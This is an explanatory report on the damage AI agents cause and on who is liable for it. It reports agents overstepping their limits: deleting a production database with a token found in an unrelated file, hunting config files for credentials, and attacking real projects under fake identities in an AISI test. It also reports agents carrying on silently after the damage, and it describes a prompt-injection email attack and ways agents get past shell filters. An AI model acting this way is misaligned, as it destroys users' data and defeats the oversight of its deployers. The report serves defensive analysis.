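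OWASP illustrates all three with a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. The assistant needs to read messages, but the mail tool its developer chose can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing instructions for the assistant. When the assistant summarises the message, it follows the instructions, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

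Replacing the tool with one that can only read mail removes the excessive functionality. The assistant may still follow the attacker's instructions, but it has no send function to call. Connecting to the mail service with read-only authorisation removes the excessive permissions, because the mail server then rejects any request to send. Requiring the user to review every draft and press "send" removes the excessive autonomy.

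The read-only tool and the read-only authorisation block the attack however cleverly the attacker words the email. Requiring the user to press send protects her only if she notices that something is wrong. Here she probably would, since a program that summarises mail has no reason to draft a message to a stranger. She would be much less likely to notice the same message in an assistant that drafts thirty replies a day.

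Fixing one cause can still leave the agent another way to do the same thing. Suppose the developer installs the read-only mail tool, but the agent also has a shell, and a settings file on the same machine holds a credential that permits sending. The agent can then write its own request to the mail server, unless that credential is also made read-only. None of the listed fixes protects the assistant's summary, however. The attacker's email can still lead the assistant to report that the user's bank wants her to call a certain number, and she would be overrelying on the assistant if she called without checking.

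### How an ordinary request ends in damage

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but agents also do damage while carrying out ordinary requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such cases, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, uses the log to distinguish overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect.

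In one case of overeager behavior, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, some on the programmer's own machine and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In another case, the agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task. It searched settings and configuration files for other tokens, which work like passwords for software, instead of asking for access. Those tokens might have belonged to a different task.

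An agent's honest mistakes are often about who owns a resource or whether it is a test copy. One entry in Anthropic's log seems to be an example. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs running on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's, and tried to delete it.

A clear label on a shared database helps prevent an agent from mistaking what the database is, but does little against an agent that has identified it correctly and goes beyond the request anyway. Anthropic points out that such overeager steps are also hard to spot for anyone reading along, because the agent's reasoning looks like sensible problem-solving. Tighter permissions help against mistakes, overeager steps and prompt injection, since a server can refuse a deletion whatever led the agent to request it.

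### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent took an overeager step and made what looks like an honest mistake. It was working for PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane that sells software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS used the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

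According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the provider Railway. This required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the provider. The agent sent a single delete command, which took nine seconds to erase the volume, including the production database that customers depended on and the backups stored with it.

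| Step | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent responds to a credential mismatch by trying to delete a volume | No technical limit; written rules for the agent were the only safeguard, and they failed |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox that hides files outside the task, or tokens that expire quickly and never sit on disk |
| It uses a token meant for domains to delete storage | A token that permits only domain operations |
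| It reaches production data from a staging task | Separate storage and separate credentials for staging and production |
| Railway's API deletes the volume at once | A confirmation that the agent cannot give itself, or a delay during which the owner can undo the deletion |
| The backups disappear with the volume | Backups that the token cannot reach |

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the full database, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Stories that relied on Crane's first post, such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's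 entire database*, describe the three months of reservations as lost.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it had unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS had used the broadest of several types, and that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which customers could narrow to one environment. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

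Even the narrower token might not have protected the data. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its services, presumably including the live ones, so a token restricted to one environment would probably have had to cover production. Only a token restricted by type of operation would have let the agent change a domain in production without also letting it delete a disk. Crane asked for that kind of restriction, but Abdelwahab's description of project tokens doesn't mention it.

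Their accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane cited a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the delete command had made backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. PocketOS therefore had a recoverable copy but could not see or restore it without Railway's help.

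Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which would make the choice of volume an honest mistake, is weak evidence of what led to the action, because a language model produced it afterwards in answer to a question. The confession is more useful for the rule it quotes, which prohibited destructive commands in git, the system that stores versions of the code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover storage volumes. Such rules prevent a dangerous action only if their writer foresees it and the agent follows them.

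### What 290 reports of damaged files have in common

PocketOS is one famous case. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from pages where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

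They looked for causes in the model, the user's review, and the harness, which is the program that runs the model's tool calls and enforces any restrictions.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), fixed rules that did not suit the task (130) |
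| User's review | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80), prompts that did not show what the action would do (31) |

The three counts overlap because a typical report had more than one cause. They add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report. A wrong command from the model could usually destroy something only if the harness had a gap or an approval had been given without thought.

The most common gap in the harness, with 77 reports, was the shell. Harnesses can control their built-in tools precisely, for instance by refusing to open a certain file, but the agent could often open the same file with a shell command, which those controls didn't cover. Some harnesses use filters to block dangerous commands, but Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which the filter checked the wording of a command and missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command, *rm*, doesn't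 stop an agent from deleting a file with a line of Python.

In the 80 auto-approved cases, users had switched on a setting that lets the agent act without asking, often nicknamed "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues explain that the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The 31 uninformative prompts show why answering them might not have helped much. A request to run a file called *setup.py* looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside. The study doesn't show how many of the 80 disasters a prompt would have prevented, because nobody knows whether those users would have approved the action.

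OWASP's three root causes, excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, recur in the harmful cases. Coding agents have a shell, which offers about as much functionality as a tool can. They normally run with all the permissions of the person who started them, which helps explain why 42% of the harmful cases reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Many users also gave the agents full autonomy because the approval prompts were tiresome.

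Among cases where the report showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% ended with the user permanently losing some or all of it, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so its own account of the work would not have alerted anyone.

These percentages describe reports, and people are more likely to report a wiped disk than a misplaced file. The harness's share may also be large partly because the researchers looked at reports filed with harness developers, which tend to describe faults in the harness. Prompt injection, with 21 reports, is probably undercounted, since victims can't report a password leak they don't notice.

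### When the organisation opens the door on purpose

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a defensible reason for giving agents wide powers. It wanted to find out the most that several models could do in a hacking exercise on a simulated network, so it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for it to be accepted. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

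AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The agents needed internet access to download tools, but their access was unrestricted. Nobody had told them to leave real targets alone. In some runs, a faulty task description made the exercise look unsolvable by the intended route. AISI discovered the activity only afterwards, through general security monitoring, because it had no dedicated system for monitoring the runs live.

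By OWASP's standard, the agents had more access than they needed to download tools, and a short list of permitted sites would have been a closer fit. But AISI also wanted conditions like those of a real attacker, so the case is less clear-cut than a forgotten plug-in. Access granted by accident has the same effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models, also being tested without safeguards, got into real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured a test environment.

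The model's behaviour was also a problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats of the exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A deployer therefore can't ensure that an agent will stay within its limits by asking whether it understands them. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Before resuming most of its tests, AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

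The incident doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would act this way, since companies normally sell these models with the filters on. But an office makes the same two choices when it connects an agent to the internet and turns off a safeguard that gets in the way, usually with less monitoring than AISI had.

### Limits that prevent harm

A limit prevents harm if it makes the damaging action impossible, regardless of what the model outputs. Security engineers derive most such limits from least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task requires.

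The simplest way to limit an agent's power is to give it fewer and narrower tools. An agent that cannot fetch web pages cannot send data to an attacker's website by that route. This works well for assistants with a fixed job, such as summarising mail or paying refunds, but less well for coding agents, which need to run programs that nobody can list in advance. The accounts and systems that coding agents use have to restrict what they can do.

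Read-only credentials stop an agent from changing anything through that account, even if it has a shell, but the agent can still leak secrets if it has some way to send data out. Per-user credentials limit the agent to what the person it is working for can access. If a mail assistant logs in as an administrator instead of as one employee, a malicious email can expose the whole company's inboxes rather than just that employee's.

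With authorisation in the downstream system, the database, mail server or payment system checks each request itself. OWASP calls for "complete mediation", in which every request is checked against the security policy. Without it, an agent can bypass a check, as with the shell loophole in Zhong and colleagues' study, where the check covered one route to the file and the agent took another. A downstream check can enforce only rules that someone could state in advance, so the shop's €50 cap would not stop a €40 refund to the wrong customer.

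Keeping test and production environments separate prevents mistakes in testing from affecting production, as long as the credentials are separate too. At PocketOS, the agent was working in a staging environment, but the separation failed because the agent could access a token that also worked in production.

Narrow limits can block work that an agent needs to do, which helps to explain why so many agents run without them. In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files and connections, stopped agents from running tests and building software. The harness then asked users whether to run the command again without the sandbox, and repeated prompts led users to turn the sandbox off altogether. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

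Letting a user grant permissions that expire after one task is a reasonable compromise. Railway's newer connection for agents works roughly like this, with short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. An agent can still misuse the permitted tools on those projects, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" overstates the protection.

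### Limits that only reduce it

Other limits make a damaging action smaller, slower or easier to reverse rather than preventing it. They are worth having because preventive limits always leave some harmful actions possible.

Backups limit the loss from a deletion to the work done since the last copy, as long as the agent cannot delete the copy too. So they should be kept under a different account, with credentials that are not stored anywhere on the agent's machine. The owner also has to know how to restore them, and PocketOS could not restore its data without help. Backups do not help with a leaked password or a payment that has already gone out.

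A delay before deletion becomes final has a similar effect. Railway's control panel already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API. The owner still has to notice the deletion in time. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, but only later in 10%, and some of those users might have missed a 48-hour window.

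Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that takes this idea further. It keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts the result. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can return to an earlier state. In eight of 11 test tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the goal, so only the user's final review could keep them out of the original files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and the user was interrupted less often. YoloFS also asks for the user's approval before it lets an agent open sensitive files, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.

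OWASP places rate limits and logging among the measures that won't prevent excessive agency but can contain the damage. If a tool can carry out *r* actions an hour, each can cost at most *L*, and somebody stops the agent after *t* hours, the loss can be at most

*r* × *t* × *L*.

An assistant limited to 20 refunds an hour of up to €50 each can lose the shop at most €3,000 in three hours. Without the hourly limit, it might pay out a thousand refunds in the same time and lose €50,000. Logging helps shorten *t* only if a person or an alarm responds to what the log records.

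The formula also shows that rate limits, which restrict the number of actions, are useless when one action is enough to do the damage, as it was at PocketOS. A single email can likewise carry every password in an inbox. When *L* is that large, the deployer has to reduce it through permissions or recoverable copies.

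## Who is liable for wrong AI output and unauthorised AI actions

When an AI system's wrong answer or damaging action gets past a deployer's limits, courts look for a person or company to hold liable, because the system owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Courts have mostly held people and companies responsible for wrong output they passed on to customers or to a court. For actions, courts have to decide whose act it was, and they have issued far fewer rulings. Contracts and insurance then determine how much of the loss stays with the party that pays first.

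### A refund promised by a chatbot

The best-known ruling on AI output comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

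In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

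Rivers decided the case under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He therefore accepted that a customer could reasonably trust the statement without checking it, even though the same trust from the airline's own staff would be overreliance.

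Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the damages seem to be $10 too low.)

The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts. The airline gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked, so the false answer may not have been a language model's hallucination. It also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so it is unclear whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. In the article *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That probably makes it easier for other courts to follow, since they need no new rule for AI.

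Such claims also require the customer to have relied on the wrong answer. The shop's customer with the 45-day-old coat would have a weak case, because she had already bought it when the assistant told her about a 60-day limit. If she had asked first and bought the coat because of the answer, she would be in Moffatt's position.

### False citations in court

Lawyers who accept AI output in court filings have a professional duty to check it. *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, set the pattern. Roberto Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief in an injury suit against an airline, and ChatGPT invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for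 more than 25 years.

Schwartz looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and could not find it. He relied on it anyway because he did not believe that ChatGPT could make up a case.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules make lawyers responsible for ensuring their filings are accurate. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The rule also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when the airline's lawyers first questioned the cases, which ChatGPT had invented. Instead,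 they filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a database of rulings on legal filings that contain AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth quarter has 117 so far, but that figure covers less than eight weeks and may still grow as he finds more rulings. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and told Robert that, all things considered, he does not think there are that many cases. Britain has far fewer known cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's tracker reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

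Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It includes people who represented themselves, so it isn't a count of careless lawyers. The decline in the count doesn't show that lawyers check more, because the count would also fall if lawyers checked as before but models invented fewer cases.

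Output from specialised legal software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up documents before answering. Newer versions may hallucinate less.

Courts hold lawyers responsible for fake citations whether or not AI produced them. In March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs of two Tennessee lawyers, who refused to answer when the court asked whether they had used AI. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain any citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The court therefore did not need to establish where the citations came from.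 LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them jointly pay their opponents' legal fees on appeal and double costs.

One of the heavier penalties came in a federal case in Oregon, where three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. According to ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*, the judge found that the lead lawyer had tried to cover this up by removing the false material and refiling. The lawyer had to pay $80,000 in fees and about $15,000 in fines, and a local lawyer on the same side had to pay about $14,000 more. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the court dismissed the clients' claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again.

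Concealment makes the penalty worse, as it did in *Mata*. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases. When a federal court asked her for copies, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. But Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the suspension was also for neglecting clients and other misconduct. She owes more than $647,000 in judgments, of which only $7,500 is for the invented cases.

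Courts differ over whether to penalise lawyers who put their names to someone else's work. The Oregon judge made the local lawyer pay because he had failed to "meaningfully participate". In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third lawyer was local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

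### How the law attributes an agent's act to its user

An AI agent can place an order or delete a file itself, whereas a false AI-generated citation has no effect until a lawyer files it. The first legal question about an agent's action is therefore whose act it was.

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without review by an individual. If a shop lets an AI agent reorder stock and the agent orders 1,000 coats instead of 100, the shop therefore cannot avoid the order just by showing that nobody read it.

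Section 14 of UETA deals with whether a contract can exist, and section 9 with who an electronic record is attributed to. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds whoever employs the tool responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. An order from an AI agent will probably bind the company that deployed it, because that company chose to do business through the agent. This becomes less certain the more the agent departs from its instructions.

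The shop could still argue that the order was a mistake and that the seller knew it. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered how to apply that argument to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold its owner's coins at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. No human knew of the prices at the time, so the court looked at what the program's author knew and intended when he wrote it. It found no intention to exploit a mistake and held the exchange liable for breach of contract. This approach works for a program with fixed rules, but it would work less well for an agent built on a language model, because the person who sets up the agent doesn't specify the price the agent will accept.

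Agency law also helps determine who is liable, but it defines an agent as a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The principal is bound by what it has authorised and by what its own conduct leads outsiders to believe it has authorised. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law that courts often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents in this sense, even when the programs malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated.

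A company may therefore find it harder to disown its software's actions than those of an employee who exceeded his authority. In the refund example, a €50 cap in the payment system stops the assistant from paying €180, but doesn't stop it from promising to. A customer who reads that promise on the shop's website has good reason to believe it, though she would not if the assistant promised €5,000 for the same coat.

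People who have no contract with the deployer, such as the owner of a file that somebody else's agent deletes, can still claim for negligence. They have to show that the deployer owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused damage. Careless permissions, such as an unrestricted token left where an agent could find it, could count as that failure. However, US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and most of the damage an office agent does is financial, so contracts matter more. After the PocketOS deletion, a car rental firm that had lost its bookings would presumably have looked first to its contract with PocketOS, regardless of how much the agent's makers or the cloud provider were at fault.

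### Two cases still in progress

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI assistant's access to Amazon's online store. The assistant is part of Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and can shop for its user. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store and, in November 2025, sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending.

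The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. The hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that on the facts before the court it was the user who accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Because the law is mainly criminal, the court also resolved doubts about its meaning against liability.

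The decision was about a temporary order, and the case went back to the district court. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as negligence, or on different facts. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users agree to. A company whose staff send a shopping agent to a site could therefore face a claim for breaching the site's terms, even if the agent's developer does not.

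Smith described a user who directs the assistant to carry out specific tasks. That reasoning is harder to apply when an agent enters a system that nobody told it to enter, as happened in AISI's hacking exercise. In such a case, the user did not intend the access, and the statute requires intent. Attributing the agent's act to the user may therefore bind him to a purchase without making him liable under a hacking law.

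In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued the vendor of a job-screening platform for discrimination, but not the employers who used it. He argued that Workday was legally the employers' agent. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through the platform. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that he was rejected every time, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

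The federal district court in northern California let that argument proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not consider Workday an "employment agency", since nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

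Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that on 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a collective action against Workday for age discrimination. Applicants aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks. Workday has continued to contest the claim, and argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held (HR Dive). None of these steps establishes that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

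The two cases treat the vendor differently because they apply different laws. Liability under the hacking statute depends on who entered a computer, which Perplexity never did, whereas liability under employment law depends on who performs the employer's functions, which Workday may have done. *Mobley* does not protect employers, however, because if Workday was their agent, they remain the principals and the applicants could have sued them as well.

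### How developers and deployers divide the loss

An injured customer usually seeks compensation from the company she dealt with. Whether that company can recover the money from its AI vendor depends first on their contract. Standard terms for business AI services commonly make the company responsible for checking output, exclude liability for lost profits, and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Vendors may also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders. For generative AI, these indemnities typically cover claims that the output infringes copyright, but seldom claims that it was wrong.

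Suppose the shop pays €6,000 a year for its refund assistant, which sends out 1,000 wrong refunds of €50 each, for a total loss of €50,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, the shop still loses at least €44,000, even if it proves that the vendor broke the contract. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small shop generally has to accept the standard ones.

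The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets some injured people bring a claim against the developer, and no contract can remove that right. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use and its ability to continue learning.

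AI systems can make a defect hard to prove, so the directive helps claimants with the evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions.

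The directive applies to software, but it excludes much of the damage in this field. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A person may have a claim if an agent deletes her family photographs. PocketOS could not claim for its bookings, because it is a company and used the data professionally. Moffatt's overpriced tickets would not qualify either, because the directive excludes pure financial loss. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own.

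A deployer can become a manufacturer by selling a system under its own name, or by substantially modifying one outside the original developer's control. Connecting a general-purpose model to powerful tools might count as such a modification, though this probably depends on what the developer foresaw. Companies can agree among themselves who will ultimately pay, as long as the agreement doesn't affect the injured person's claim. For harm outside the directive, claimants depend on contract and on each country's law of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

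Insurance may cover the remaining liability, though some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, arising out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that wording, a company might lose cover for a mistake because an employee used a chatbot to draft one paragraph.

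These exclusions apply only where an insurer adds them to a policy, so a deployer has to read its own. For bad advice, the relevant policy is usually professional liability insurance, because general liability insurance rarely covers the financial consequences, even without an AI exclusion. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. The start-up Armilla launched one such policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. It pays when a system performs worse than initially expected, so it probably would not cover a single wrong answer from a chatbot that otherwise works as expected.

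### Two defences

Blaming the AI is a poor defence for a deployer. Air Canada tried a version of it and lost. The UETA commentary and the Restatement treat software as its user's tool, and the Ninth Circuit also called Perplexity's assistant a tool. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has gone further, barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

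The California law preserves other defences, some of which come close to the one it prohibits. A deployer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the agent's action, or that someone else was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument has some force when an agent behaves in a truly novel way, but it is likely to weaken as reports of similar incidents accumulate. For example, a company will find it hard to call a coding agent's deletion of files unforeseeable after hundreds of public accounts of such deletions.

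Saying "the AI did it" can also be true and useful when a company says it to its vendor. If the shop can show that the assistant failed to apply a correctly configured limit, it may have a claim against the vendor under their contract, but it still has to pay its customer.

Human approval is an even weaker defence for an organisation facing an outsider's claim. Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, so once the clerk clicks "approve", the refund is more clearly the shop's act than before. In the citation cases, the approval itself was the violation. The court sanctioned LoDuca for approving the *Mata* brief without reading the cases. In a later Sixth Circuit case, a lawyer with a clean 40-year record admitted that three false quotations in his briefs came from AI and that he had failed to review the draft adequately. He did not argue that having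 looked at it excused him.

Human approval can help a deployer accused of negligence, because a careful review is evidence of reasonable care. But the deployer has to show that the review was real, and logs may be evidence that it wasn't, for example if a clerk approved 200 refunds in ten minutes, or if an applicant received a rejection before anyone had opened his file. Some laws separately require human oversight, and a token review may breach that duty too.

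A vendor can make better use than a deployer of the argument that an employee approved the output. If the vendor's terms require the deployer to check every output, the vendor can blame a bad result on the employee who approved it. Under such terms, a shop clerk's approval of a wrong output weakens the shop's claim against the vendor but not the customer's claim against the shop.

An employee's approval can affect whether insurance covers a loss. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), fraudsters tricked an oil company's staff into sending a supplier's payments to a new bank account. The Fifth Circuit held that the company's computer-fraud policy did not cover the loss, because employees had authorised the transfers and the fraudulent email was only incidental to them. In 2018 the Second and Sixth Circuits found for the policyholders in similar cases. None of these cases involved AI, but an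 insurer could make the same argument if a finance clerk approved a payment because a manipulated AI assistant described it as safe.

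## Laws and regulators that require human oversight

The law requires human review for some decisions, and a regulator can penalise a company that skips it even if nobody lost money. In a private lawsuit, a careful human review is at most evidence that the company took reasonable care.

Most of these laws cover decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. The €180 coat refund would probably fall outside nearly all of them. The PocketOS deletion probably would too, because the agent destroyed data but made no decision about a person.

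The EU's AI Act requires human review for certain systems. Data protection law in the EU, Britain and California restricts companies, or gives the people affected extra rights, when a decision is made without real human involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that under UK law human review can be a requirement and can also affect whether such restrictions or rights apply.

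| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | Adopted, but applies only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Applies; amendments to the GDPR are under negotiation |
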